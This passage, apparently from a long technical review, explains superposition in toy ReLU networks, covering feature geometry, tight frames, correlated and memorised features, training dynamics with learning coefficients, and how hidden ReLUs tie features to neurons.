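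With up to 2m features, many arrangements have no positive overlaps at all, and the one-feature loss cannot choose between them. The choice then depends on inputs with several active features. Three equal features in a plane are the simplest example, and Elhage and colleagues describe the equilateral triangle as the optimal strategy for them. The obvious alternative is an antipodal pair with the third feature perpendicular to it. For directions of length 1 and zero biases, the losses are (own calculation):

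| Feature strengths when active | Triangle | Pair plus a dedicated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 3p²/8 + p³/8 | p²/3 |
| Always 1 | 3p²/2 + 3p³/2 | 2p² |

For features that are only on or off, the triangle is better whenever p is below 1/3. For the uniform strengths that Elhage and colleagues used, the pair is slightly better at every p, because unequal strengths reduce the loss from pairing, as they do with two features in one dimension. Adjusting the lengths and biases could change the comparison when p is large, but not when features are very sparse. For sparse features, the triangle is still a local minimum among arrangements of unit directions, because slightly turning any of its arms raises the loss. Training can therefore stay at a triangle once it reaches one, which may be one reason triangles occur in the large networks.

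### Why the shapes come in perpendicular groups

The Thomson solution for five charges is a triangular bipyramid, with three charges around the equator and one at each pole. Five features sharing three dimensions equally would each have a dimensionality of 3/5, but Elhage and colleagues found points at 2/3 and 1/2 rather than a cluster at 3/5. The three features on the equator form a triangle, which gives each a dimensionality of 2/3. The two at the poles form an antipodal pair perpendicular to the triangle, which gives each 1/2, as in the rock, paper, scissors and coin example.

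A tegum product is a shape built from smaller shapes in perpendicular subspaces. An octahedron, for example, is the tegum product of three antipodal pairs. Features in different subspaces don't interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is the advantage of a tegum product, because interference from many features at once could greatly increase the loss. Tegum products may also explain why a network with 30 dimensions contains familiar two- and three-dimensional shapes, since the full arrangement could be a tegum product of many small ones.

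When an arrangement has no positive overlaps, such a division follows from linear algebra. If a group of directions has no acute angles between them and cannot be divided into perpendicular subgroups, it can have at most one more member than the number of dimensions it spans. So if a network stores 45 features in 30 dimensions without positive overlaps, they must fall into at least 15 perpendicular groups, and 60 features must form 30 antipodal pairs (own calculation). This argument does not cover pentagons and antiprisms, which contain positive overlaps.

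### Tight frames

All the shapes in the first table can cover their space evenly, in a sense that mathematicians make precise with the notion of a tight frame. Choose any vector v of length 1, project every feature direction onto it, and add up the squares. The directions form a tight frame if this sum is the same number A for every choice of v. In matrix form, the condition is

W W^T = A × (identity matrix)

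*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the triangle as an example. Three unit directions at 120 degrees form a tight frame with A = 3/2. In every tight frame of unit directions, A equals the number of features per dimension, and each feature has dimensionality 1/A.

The matrix WW^T, called the frame operator, has a row and a column for each hidden dimension, while the Gram matrix W^T W has a row and a column for each feature. Renumbering the features reorders the Gram matrix but doesn't change the frame operator, so the frame operator is convenient for finding shapes when nobody knows which features belong together.

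For the five directions in the rock, paper, scissors and coin example, Ivanov and colleagues write the weights as

```
        rock   paper   sciss.   heads   tails
W  =     1/2    1/2     -1        0       0
        √3/2  -√3/2      0        0       0
          0      0       0        1      -1
```

Multiplying W by its transpose gives

```
          3/2    0     0
WW^T  =    0    3/2    0
           0     0     2
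```

The first two diagonal entries come from the triangle, and the third comes from the pair. For example, the squares in the first row of W are 1/4, 1/4 and 1, which add up to 3/2. Because 3/2 and 2 differ, the five directions together are not a tight frame, but the triangle and the pair are each a tight frame in their own subspace. 3/2 and 2 are the eigenvalues of the frame operator, the factors by which it stretches vectors in the plane and along the axis. Dividing each feature's squared length by its eigenvalue gives back the dimensionalities, 2/3 for the hand-game features and 1/2 for the coin features.

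Ivanov and colleagues tested how far this picture holds by training 3,200 networks with n = 1,024 equally important features. They combined 32 widths, from 16 to 512, with 50 levels of sparsity, from 0 to 0.99, and trained two networks at each setting. In every region of this grid, the dimensionalities added up to approximately m, the maximum possible. This result is less informative where features far outnumber dimensions, because random weights give nearly the same total there.

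They then proved that if the total is exactly m, the features divide into perpendicular groups, each of which is a tight frame. For a given frame operator, each feature's dimensionality has an upper limit, called its leverage score, and the leverage scores always add up to m, the number of dimensions. If the dimensionalities also add up to m, every feature must reach its limit. A feature does so only if its direction is an eigenvector of the frame operator, meaning that the operator stretches or shrinks the direction without turning it. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features form one group per eigenvalue.

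For example, two unit directions at 45 degrees in a plane each have a dimensionality of 2/3, so their total is 4/3, short of the possible 2 (own calculation). The frame operator turns both directions, so neither is an eigenvector.

The trained networks meet the condition only approximately. Ivanov and colleagues found that the gap was small in all runs but somewhat larger at high sparsity, where a few features spread over many eigenvalues instead of belonging to a single group. The group structure was known before their proof, since *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* showed in 2022 that a matrix using all its capacity divides into perpendicular blocks.

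Neither result determines which tight frames a network will contain. Five unit directions can also form a single tight frame across all three dimensions, with a dimensionality of 3/5 each and a total of 3. This would use the available capacity as fully as a triangle and a pair, with less total squared overlap, 3.33 compared with 3.5 (own calculation). Shi and colleagues show that, for unit directions, tight frames are exactly the arrangements that minimise total squared overlap. For example, the regular pentagon reaches the minimum for five features in two dimensions.

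However, total squared overlap and the frame operator both ignore signs. Reversing "rock" leaves WW^T unchanged but turns rock's overlaps with paper and scissors from −1/2 into +1/2, which makes a large difference in a ReLU network. By the rule about groups without acute angles, five directions that form one tight frame in three dimensions must have some positive overlaps, whereas the triangle and the pair have none. The tight-frame results therefore explain why the shapes are so regular, but the preference for small groups probably comes from the ReLU.

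The quadratic model in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* fits this explanation. Its loss penalises positive and negative overlaps equally, and its weights always form one large, less regular block. A large block lets a network divide capacity freely among its features, whereas each small block must occupy a whole number of dimensions.

Arrangements that are only nearly tight can still be useful. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, for on-off features, ReLU(W^T W x + b) is positive for exactly the active features with high probability if W is nearly tight, no overlap is large, and the expected number of active features is at most of the order of m/log n. Guo and colleagues derived a critical width of order E log(n/E) for a trained network, which has a similar form. In wide networks, it may thus matter more that the directions cover the space evenly and overlap little than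 that they form recognisable polygons.

### Features that are rarer, correlated or mutually exclusive

Real features differ in frequency and depend on one another, so the identical independent features of the uniform experiment are a special case. Elhage and colleagues first varied the frequency of a single feature. With five features in two dimensions, each active 5 per cent of the time, the best network they found was a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the other four moved towards it. Below some frequency, the network dropped the rare feature and arranged the other four as two antipodal pairs.

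The collapse is a jump between two shapes whose losses cross, and the losses in the previous section show why it happens. At p = 0.05, two pairs add about 0.0017 to the loss, and dropping the fifth feature adds about 0.016. If the fifth feature is active only 0.5 per cent of the time, dropping it adds only about 0.0017 (own calculation). Dropping it also lowers the loss on the four common features, because they have no positive overlaps when arranged as two pairs. Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the best, because training in two hidden dimensions often ended in a poorer arrangement.

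They also tried features that depend on one another. In a correlated set, the features are either all active or all inactive, but their strengths are still independent. Fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals would be an idealised example. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

The trained networks placed correlated features at right angles when there was room. With less room, they placed the features side by side, so that each raised the other's output. With still less, they merged the features into a single direction, their principal component, which keeps the sum of the two features and discards the difference. Anticorrelated features tended to end up opposite each other.

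The case of two equally important features sharing one dimension explains most of this pattern (own calculation). If the features are always active together, an antipodal pair makes errors on every active input and has a loss of p/3, which is worse than the loss of p/3 − p²/4 from dropping one feature. Merging them so that both outputs are the average of the two strengths gives a loss of only p/12. If the features are never active together, the antipodal pair makes no errors.

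Sparsity affects whether correlated features merge. Elhage and colleagues trained a network on six features in three correlated pairs. When the data was very sparse, the features formed a hexagon with correlated partners next to each other. As the data became denser, partners gradually merged, until the network was doing principal component analysis. In a larger network with two correlated sets, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular even though the network as a whole was in superposition. If real networks behave similarly, the features active on any one kind of input may hardly interfere with each other.

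### Arranging training examples instead of features

The networks described so far were trained on a practically unlimited supply of fresh inputs. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same ReLU model on a fixed set of T examples, reused throughout training. The model had 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions. Each feature was active with probability 0.001, so an example had ten active features on average. They also rescaled every example to length 1.

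With small training sets, the network arranges the training examples, rather than the features, in a regular shape. The columns of W look disordered, but the hidden vectors h = Wx for the T training examples form a regular polygon with T corners. Each example has a dimensionality of 2/T.

Two dimensions can hold many more examples than features, of which they hold only about five. Two features are sometimes active together, but every input is exactly one training example, so the examples are perfectly anticorrelated. Neighbouring corners of a 20-sided polygon are 18 degrees apart, so their overlap is 95 per cent of the squared length. A negative bias can remove the false signal from this overlap, but it also removes 95 per cent of the true signal. Hidden vectors about 4.5 times as long would restore the true signal to full strength (own calculation, for examples with no active features in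 common). The model would produce nonsense for an input that mixed two examples, but the training set contains no such input.

With large training sets, five of the 10,000 features form a pentagon and the network barely represents the rest. The five have dimensionalities somewhat below 2/5, which Henighan and colleagues attribute to the combined effect of the very short columns of the other 9,995. With training sets of intermediate size, neither the examples nor the features form a clear pattern, and the error on new inputs peaks. Adam Jermyn independently reproduced all three regimes, but his networks needed about 20,000 examples to reach the pentagon, compared with about 5,000 in the original, and nobody could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn obtained very similar shapes with a tenth as many features.

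Jermyn also tested what determines the training set size at which networks start arranging features instead of individual examples. It depended on how often the features occurred, but not on weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Networks with two hidden dimensions began to arrange features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training set. The pattern was less clear with more hidden dimensions. Repeating an example can make the network represent it in place of a feature. In a training set of 30,000, an example that appeared five times replaced one of the pentagon's features.

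These experiments show that a regular shape, such as a polygon, indicates only that the network keeps a few things apart in a small space. Those things may be general properties of the data or individual items the network has memorised.

### Clusters and circles in word data

These experiments used simple synthetic correlations, in which features were active together, never together, or independently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) instead uses correlations from real text. Its input features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each input records which of these words occur in a passage. The network is still the ReLU model, and the experimenters still know every feature.

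Prieto and colleagues first tested twelve synthetic features whose correlations run in a cycle, like the months of a year. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the features' directions form a circle in the order of the cycle. With six to ten, they form antipodal pairs. With twelve, every feature has its own dimension and the cycle is no longer visible in the weights.

Twelve directions evenly spaced around a circle also form a regular polygon and a tight frame. Unlike in the pentagon, their order is meaningful, because features that tend to be active together are neighbours. The directions are also much shorter than the pentagon's. If the network used only two dimensions and behaved like the best linear one, each direction would have a squared length of 1/6 (own calculation). A feature active alone would then be reconstructed at a sixth of its strength, and most of a normal reconstruction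 would come from correlated features. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference, because the overlap adds to the true signal.

They also attribute the influence of weight decay to short directions. Storing n features as nearly independent unit directions requires a total squared length of about n, but the best linear solution requires only m. Weight decay and narrow hidden layers therefore both favour constructive interference if a few patterns account for most of the correlations.

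The word data gave the same result. With 200 hidden dimensions, the directions formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Their plots flatten many dimensions into two, which can distort distances, so they are better evidence that related words lie close together than of how sharp the groups are.

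In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" lay in the same direction as December. When "December" and "Christmas" occur in the same passage, the overlap helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". If all the months occur, their contributions nearly cancel, so they cause no false signal. A linear readout recovered 98 per cent of the variance of the month features, so the network was not relying on the ReLU to tell them apart.

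The network needs both constructive interference and the ReLU to reconstruct other words. It can hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when that is the only active word, but the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages that contain it. When those words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal for it.

Structure also disappears at different widths for different groups of words. As the hidden layer widens, the months become nearly perpendicular to one another while the first ten Roman numerals still form an ordered pattern. Prieto and colleagues have no general rule for when each mechanism dominates. Their results do show that the regular polygons formed by unrelated features depend on the features being unrelated, since the same kind of network arranges related features in clusters and ordered circles.

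### What researchers have found in language models

When Elhage and colleagues reported these shapes, they wrote that the structure seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true", and they thought there was a good chance it was at least partly specific to the toy model.

Later evidence supports that caution. Prieto and colleagues recount that studies of language models have reported clusters of related features and ordered circles for months and days of the week, where the original toy model would have suggested small regular polygons. Shi and colleagues add that some quantities in language models vary along curved surfaces and that some concepts occupy several dimensions, although it is unclear how common either is. Ivanov and colleagues can apply their frame-operator methods to any weight matrix, but their classification of shapes requires networks to use almost all of their capacity, which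 they have confirmed only in toy models.

A circle like the one in the word data can have a different origin. Some networks learn to add numbers on a clock face, as in 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock, and arrange the numbers in a circle even though the numbers are not correlated in the data. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing features that record whether something is present from features that record a value. The network stores the sine and cosine of an angle as two ordinary features, each with its own direction, and the numbers lie on a circle only when plotted against those two values, so the circle does not require superposition.

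Prieto and colleagues tested this explanation on a network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, such as that Seattle is north-west of Denver. A linear readout trained on some of the cities placed the others correctly on the map. Keeping only the directions that store the coordinates reduced accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them reduced it to 22 per cent. So a map or a circle inside a language model could reflect either which words occur together or a quantity that the model needs for a calculation. Checking whether the words co-occur in the matching pattern can help distinguish the two, but the researchers leave the harder cases in realistic models to future work.

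## How does the arrangement form during a training run?

Almost everything described so far concerns networks that have finished training. Elhage and colleagues also looked briefly at how the weights changed during a few training runs. They chose these runs because they were striking, so the results show what can happen rather than what usually happens. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) later analyzed a two-dimensional version of the model in much more detail in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*.

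### A run that ends in antipodal pairs

The first run uses many features of equal importance and sparsity, and ends with the features in antipodal pairs, each with a dimensionality of 1/2. Elhage and colleagues plotted every feature's dimensionality throughout training, next to the loss. Some features stay near one value for a while and then jump to another, and some swap places. The loss drops suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

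The limit on total capacity helps explain the swapping, because once a network uses all its capacity, one feature can gain capacity only if another loses some. For example, if a dropped feature replaces one of the features in a pair, its value rises from 0 to 1/2 and the replaced feature's value falls from 1/2 to 0.

These jumps are fast, but a feature still passes through the values in between because training changes the weights only a little at each step. Suppose three features have unit-length directions in a plane. Two start as an antipodal pair, with the third perpendicular to them, and the pair then bends away from the third until the three form an equilateral triangle. Halfway through the turn, the third feature's dimensionality has fallen from 1 to 0.88, and that of the other two has risen from 0.50 to 0.55 (own calculation). All three end at 2/3.

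Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many such jumps, each too small to see. This is plausible because if a network represents 60 of 400 equal features, the other 340 account for most of its loss, and representing one more removes only about 0.3 per cent of their share (own calculation). But the curve would look just as smooth if no feature had jumped, so testing the idea requires examining the weights as well as the loss.

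### Six features in three dimensions

The second run has six features in three hidden dimensions, so each feature direction can be drawn as an arrow in 3D space. The features form two correlated sets of three, and the features in each set are always active together.

The network first learns roughly what a linear network would, which is principal component analysis. When features are very sparse, the sum of a set's three features, scaled to unit length, has about ten times the variance of any difference between them scaled the same way (own calculation). The best linear solution therefore uses two dimensions for the two sums, leaving only one for the differences. At this stage the hidden layer encodes which set is active and how strongly, but little about the individual members.

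The bundled directions then split apart. Elhage and colleagues compare this with earlier work on hierarchical features, where a network's vectors for related items also began together and separated later. Each stage appears as a distinct stretch of the loss curve.

From here, some runs go straight to an antiprism, two parallel triangles with one turned relative to the other. Others first organise the features into antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues presume that the route depends on which shape the weights are closest to when the previous stage ends, but they did not test this.

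The final shape is an octahedron, which the paper describes as a strong attractor. Each feature sits opposite one from the other set, so the three features in a set are perpendicular to one another. Each set forms one of two opposite triangular faces. An octahedron is an antiprism of a particular height, so an antiprism with one set on each triangle only has to become taller or flatter to form the octahedron (own calculation).

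It makes sense for partners to come from different sets, because different sets are rarely active together. At p = 0.1, a pair from the same set adds ten times as much to the loss as a pair from different sets (own calculation).

### Polygons as resting points of the loss

Chen, Lau and colleagues simplified the problem further. Their network has two hidden dimensions and, in the main experiments, six features. Every input has exactly one active feature, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This is the limit of extreme sparsity, excluding inputs with no active features.

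The average loss then has an exact formula. Let u be the squared length of a feature's direction and b its bias, with b between −u and 0. In units where a feature whose output is always zero costs 1, the error on the feature itself is

(1 − u)² − 3(1 − u)b + 3b² + b³/u² + b³/u

Every other feature that overlaps with it by a positive amount a, larger than −b, adds

(a + b)³/a

The loss is the sum of these costs over all six features, divided by 18. If the biases are zero, the two expressions reduce to (1 − u)² and a², the error and interference terms from the earlier single-feature calculation.

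A critical point is a setting of the weights and biases at which the gradient is zero, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. It can be a minimum or a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, with any leftover features dropped. The table below gives the best lengths and biases for polygons with four, five and six corners. I calculated the last two columns from the formula.

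| Polygon | Length of each direction | Bias | Cost per represented feature | Total cost for six features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Pentagon | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.047 | 1.24 |
| Hexagon | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.145 | 0.87 |

The square reconstructs four features perfectly and ignores two. The hexagon represents all six and has the lowest total loss. Its loss on each feature is still about three times that of a feature represented in the pentagon, partly because its large negative bias sets any feature weaker than about 0.35 to zero.

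Chen and colleagues found 18 families of critical points for six features and do not claim that the list is complete. Many are squares with some corners unused. Each feature in these families is represented, waiting or dead. A represented feature has a direction and a working output. A waiting feature has no direction, but its positive bias makes its output equal the feature's average value, 1/12. A dead feature has a bias so negative that its output is always zero.

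### What the local learning coefficient measures

The loss is much more sensitive to the exact values of the weights at some critical points than at others. The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures this sensitivity. For the pentagon and hexagon, λ is half the number of independent directions in which changing the parameters raises the loss.

The network has 18 parameters: 12 weights and 6 biases. In the hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions affect the loss and λ is half that, 8.5. In the pentagon with a dead sixth feature, that feature's two weights and its bias can also vary within limits without affecting the loss. This leaves 14 directions, so λ is 7. If the sixth feature is waiting instead, its column must be zero and its bias exactly 1/12, so λ is again 8.5.

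A lower coefficient means more parameter settings do nearly as well. If the permitted extra loss shrinks by a factor of 100, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks by a factor of 10^14 around the pentagon and 10^17 around the hexagon (own calculation). The pentagon is simpler in this sense, because it takes less precision to specify.

### From pentagon to hexagon as the data grow

Bayesian statistics is another way to fit the same network. It starts with a prior probability for every setting of the parameters, then adjusts these probabilities according to how well each setting explains n examples. The result, called the posterior, assigns probabilities to all settings at once, so it has no training path.

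Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe for models such as neural networks, predicts how much posterior probability collects around each critical point. The quantity to compare is the free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ log n + c

Here L is the loss at the critical point, and a lower F means a higher probability. The constant c depends mainly on the prior, which in these experiments penalises large weights. With few examples, a simple solution can be the most probable despite a high loss. As n grows, nL grows faster than log n, so the loss eventually determines which solution is most probable.

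Between the pentagon and the hexagon, the loss falls from 0.06874 to 0.04819, λ rises by 1.5 and c rises by about 2.75. Setting the two free energies equal gives

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

which has its solution at n = 601. The formula favours the pentagon by about 6 to 1 at 500 examples and the hexagon by about 6 to 1 at 700. The prior makes a considerable difference, because without the constant the crossover would come at about 445 (own calculations).

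To check the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which visits each region of parameter settings roughly in proportion to its probability. They used ten datasets for each value of n and drew 3,000 samples per dataset. They classified each sample by the number of corners in the outline of its six directions and the number of positive biases. The most common shape changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples, as predicted.

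The agreement is good evidence for the theory in this range, but not far outside it. Below about 400 examples, many samples didn't resemble any known critical point closely enough to classify reliably. At 4,000 examples, the sampler failed because most of its chains started near a pentagon and hardly ever left, even though the hexagon has the lower loss.

### Gradient descent among the same polygons

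Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a single setting of the weights step by step to reduce the loss, estimating the slope from a small batch of examples each time. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples in batches of 20. In one set of experiments, they started from a square with a little random noise and trained for 4,500 passes through the data. In another, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100 and trained for 5,000 passes.

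The loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped, and the level stretches matched the losses of the known critical points. At each drop, the estimated local learning coefficient rose. One run went through the first three arrangements in this table, and the list of observed transitions also includes the step from the third to the fourth:

| Arrangement | Represented | Waiting | Dead | Loss | Estimated λ | Exact λ |
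|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one unused corner | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.153 | 4.1 | – |
| Square | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.104 | 5.8 | – |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.069 | 7.7 | 7 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.062 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 9.0 | 8.5 |

The run therefore moves from high loss and low complexity to low loss and higher complexity. The table's estimates of λ were measured separately at each critical point, with settings tuned by hand. During training, the settings had to stay fixed, and some estimates for the simplest arrangements came out negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient. The ordering of the estimates is more trustworthy than their values, but even the ordering is unreliable when two arrangements are close in λ. For example, the exact λ is the same for the last two rows, but their estimates differ by 0.9.

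In every published transition except the step from the third row to the fourth, exactly one waiting feature gains a direction and the number of dead features stays the same (own count). This is expected because a dead output produces no gradient that could raise its bias. The pattern explains where many runs stop. A run whose first plateau has three dead features ends with three represented ones, and a run that begins with two dead features ends with four.

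No run went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon's loss is 30 per cent lower. Chen and colleagues calculated that when the pentagon leaves out a sixth feature, every small change except a rotation raises the loss. The pentagon is therefore a local minimum, much like the coexisting minima McGrath found with two features. Chen and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may cross to the hexagon, but with a low probability at each step.

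The posterior and gradient descent can therefore settle at the same critical points, but they need not follow the same path between them. Chen and colleagues propose that whenever training moves from one critical point to another, the posterior should make the same change at some number of examples, n. They call this one-way link the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their free-energy calculations support it for most of the observed transitions. For two of the earliest, from one represented feature to two, the result is inconclusive because the predicted crossovers come at small n, where the approximation is weakest.

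None of these runs began from ordinary random weights. The square was chosen to make transitions easier to see, but fewer than ten of 30 random seeds produced one. The posterior samples had already been fitted to 100 examples. The experiments are good evidence that a network near one polygon can move to another in this order, but they provide little evidence about how a network first gets near a polygon.

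### The equations of motion

The spectral theory of Ivanov and colleagues also applies to training. They study gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise from batches. Writing M for the Gram matrix WᵀW, they derive

dM/dt = −(MΦ + ΦM)

The matrix Φ has a row and a column for each feature. Each entry is minus the average product of one feature's reconstruction error and another's activity, leaving out any output that the ReLU has set to zero. Since Φ depends on the weights only through M, the current lengths, overlaps and biases determine how the arrangement will change. The orientation of the whole arrangement affects neither this change nor the output.

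They also prove that gradient flow preserves symmetry. For example, if two features are interchangeable in the data and start with identical directions and biases, they stay identical, so they can't become an antipodal pair even if that would lower the loss. Training can separate them only if there is some initial difference between them, however small, or some noise.

The eigenvectors of M divide the features into groups that do not interfere with one another. Ivanov and colleagues prove that these eigenvectors stop turning when they are also eigenvectors of Φ. They also prove that sufficiently symmetric tight frames, described in the previous section, meet this condition when all features are equally sparse. They call such an arrangement a spectral fixed point. Its eigenvalues can still change, so its directions may still grow or shrink.

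A fixed point need not be stable, even though the theorem has "stability" in its title. A pencil balanced on its tip is at a fixed point, but the slightest push topples it. Eight equally sparse features at the corners of a cube are also at an unstable fixed point. They meet the condition because they form a symmetric tight frame, but turning one face even slightly towards the square antiprism lowers the one-feature loss of the previous section (own calculation).

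In the main text, Ivanov and colleagues are more cautious and only hypothesise that the shapes remain stable under gradient descent. Proving this would require showing that a network returns to its shape after a small disturbance, which their theorem does not cover. Chen and colleagues established stability for particular polygons in two dimensions, but only for inputs with one active feature.

### What a sudden change implies

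The loss can drop suddenly without anything new appearing. For a single feature with zero bias and no neighbours, training changes the feature's length but not its direction. Under gradient flow, its squared length u grows at a rate proportional to u(1 − u). If u starts at one millionth, reaching 0.1 takes nearly three-quarters of the time needed to reach 0.9 (own calculation). The feature therefore seems to appear abruptly on a plot, even though its direction was there from the first step.

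Conversely, the loss can fall a long way without any sudden change. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied networks with 1,024 features and a narrower hidden layer. The matrix W was kept at its random starting values, and only the biases and a square matrix inside the hidden layer were trained. The square matrix can stretch or rotate the hidden space as a whole, but it can't move one feature's direction independently of the others. The loss fell smoothly, and over the middle of training it was roughly proportional to 1/t, where t is the training time. All the features improved in parallel. Since W never changes, these runs can't show how an arrangement forms, but they do show that a falling loss is not by itself evidence that one is forming.

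The Gram matrix gives a better test because it records both the lengths of the directions and the angles between them. If only the lengths change during a jump, the network has strengthened or weakened directions it already had, but if the angles change too, the arrangement itself is different. The step from a square to a pentagon changes the arrangement, since a square with a little noise contains nothing like a pentagon for training to strengthen. The angle between neighbours falls from 90 to 72 degrees, the directions lengthen by 17 per cent, and the biases turn negative.

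The data and the architecture make the pentagon a critical point of the loss before the first training step, whatever the starting weights. Someone who thinks that training only selects could therefore say that the pentagon was available all along. But being a critical point means that the network would stay in that arrangement if it reached it, which doesn't imply that its starting weights already contained a pentagon.

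## Why do activation functions tie features to particular neurons?

A pentagon in the basic model's hidden layer can have any orientation, so it need not line up with either of that layer's two neurons. In many real networks, however, some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that each lines up with a single feature. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to a privileged basis, a set of axes in the hidden layer that the architecture or training procedure treats differently from other directions.

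### Rotating the hidden layer

An orthogonal matrix O rotates or reflects the hidden space without changing any length or angle. If OW replaces W in the basic model, then

(OW)^T (OW) = W^T O^T O W = W^T W

because O^T O is the identity matrix. The weights affect the output only through W^T W, so every output stays the same.

If two features in two hidden dimensions have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Turning both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, which makes them polysemantic, but the network computes exactly what it did before, and the features are still perpendicular and don't interfere. This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by the feature directions and not by the neurons. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) makes the same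 point about any two linear layers in a row, since the second can undo any rotation the first applies.

If nothing favours the axes, features should rarely line up with them, so regular alignment needs an explanation. About 5 per cent of random directions lie within ten degrees of an axis in three dimensions, and only about 0.2 per cent in five dimensions (own calculation).

### Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer

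The simplest way to privilege the axes is to apply a ReLU to each hidden neuron:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

The rotated example no longer reproduces its input in this network. When only the second feature is active, at strength 1, the first neuron receives −0.71 and the second receives 0.71. The ReLU replaces the −0.71 with zero, so the output is 0.5 for both features instead of 0 for the first and 1 for the second (own calculation). The rotation leaves W^T W unchanged, but W^T W no longer determines the output. Only rotations and reflections that reorder the neurons are still guaranteed to leave the output unchanged.

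This can force features onto neurons (own calculation). Suppose five neurons recover five features exactly, whatever the features' strengths. All five neurons must be on whenever all five features are active, because four numbers cannot encode five independent strengths. No weight can therefore be negative, because its neuron would switch off whenever that feature was strong and the others were weak. Without negative weights, the neurons behave linearly, and exact recovery requires the five columns of W to be perpendicular. Two columns without negative entries are perpendicular only if they share no neuron, so each feature has its own neuron. In the basic model, any five perpendicular directions of length 1 would work equally well.

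### Ten features and five neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained this network with n = 10 features, m = 5 neurons and importances I_i = 0.75^i. As the features became sparser, the neurons changed from monosemantic to polysemantic:

| Probability of being active, p | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2, shared by three features | 6 |
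| 0.15 | 2 | 3, shared by five features | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4, shared by six features | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5, shared by eight features | 8 |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 5, with two neurons per feature | 10 |

In the middle rows, the same network contains both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Where the published descriptions specify which features have monosemantic neurons, those features are the most important ones.

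The polysemantic neurons are still closely tied to the axes, because each feature corresponds to a set of neurons. At p = 0.12, one neuron separates important features from unimportant ones. Each important feature also uses two of the other three neurons, and each unimportant feature uses one. Three neurons give three possible pairs and three single neurons, which accounts for all six features. The code for eight features follows the same pattern, with sets of three neurons and single neurons chosen from four. In the last row, ten features use all ten pairs that five neurons can form (own counts).

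The second row of the table shows how such a code differs from the earlier geometry. Its two shared neurons hold one feature in the direction (1, 1) and two others in opposite directions, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The hidden ReLU makes these two interfere with the (1, 1) feature, even though both are perpendicular to it and the corresponding entries of the Gram matrix are zero. For example, when the (1, −1) feature is active, the ReLU sets its negative component to zero, so only the first neuron is active. If all three directions have length 1 and the biases are zero, this adds 0.5 to the output of the (1, 1) feature (own calculation). The (1, 1) feature doesn't interfere with the other two, because the contributions of the two neurons cancel.

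These small networks were hard to optimise, so Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 for each setting, and the table describes the one with the lowest loss. They say that typical solutions are "often similar" but do not report how often a single run reaches the one shown. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, replicated all the experiments on privileged bases. He described his findings as identical in a comment published with the paper.

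A more serious weakness of the model is that its task is to copy the input, which a hidden ReLU makes harder. If each hidden neuron has a bias, training makes all these biases positive, which moves the neurons into the range where a ReLU changes nothing. Because the inputs never exceed 1, a large enough vector of hidden biases c keeps every neuron positive, so the hidden layer is Wx + c. The output bias can then subtract the constant W^T c, which leaves exactly the basic model, whose hidden layer can again be rotated without changing the output (own calculation).

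The version in the table has no hidden biases, but Elhage and colleagues found that with enough features the network imitates a bias by averaging over many of them. This is one reason they kept the model small. An activation function therefore privileges the neuron axes only while the network operates near the function's bend.

### A task that needs the ReLU

To remove this escape route, Elhage and colleagues gave the network a calculation that depends on its hidden ReLUs. Active features are now drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the target for each output is the feature's absolute value. The input and output weights are separate:

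h = ReLU(W_1 x)

y' = ReLU(W_2 h + b)

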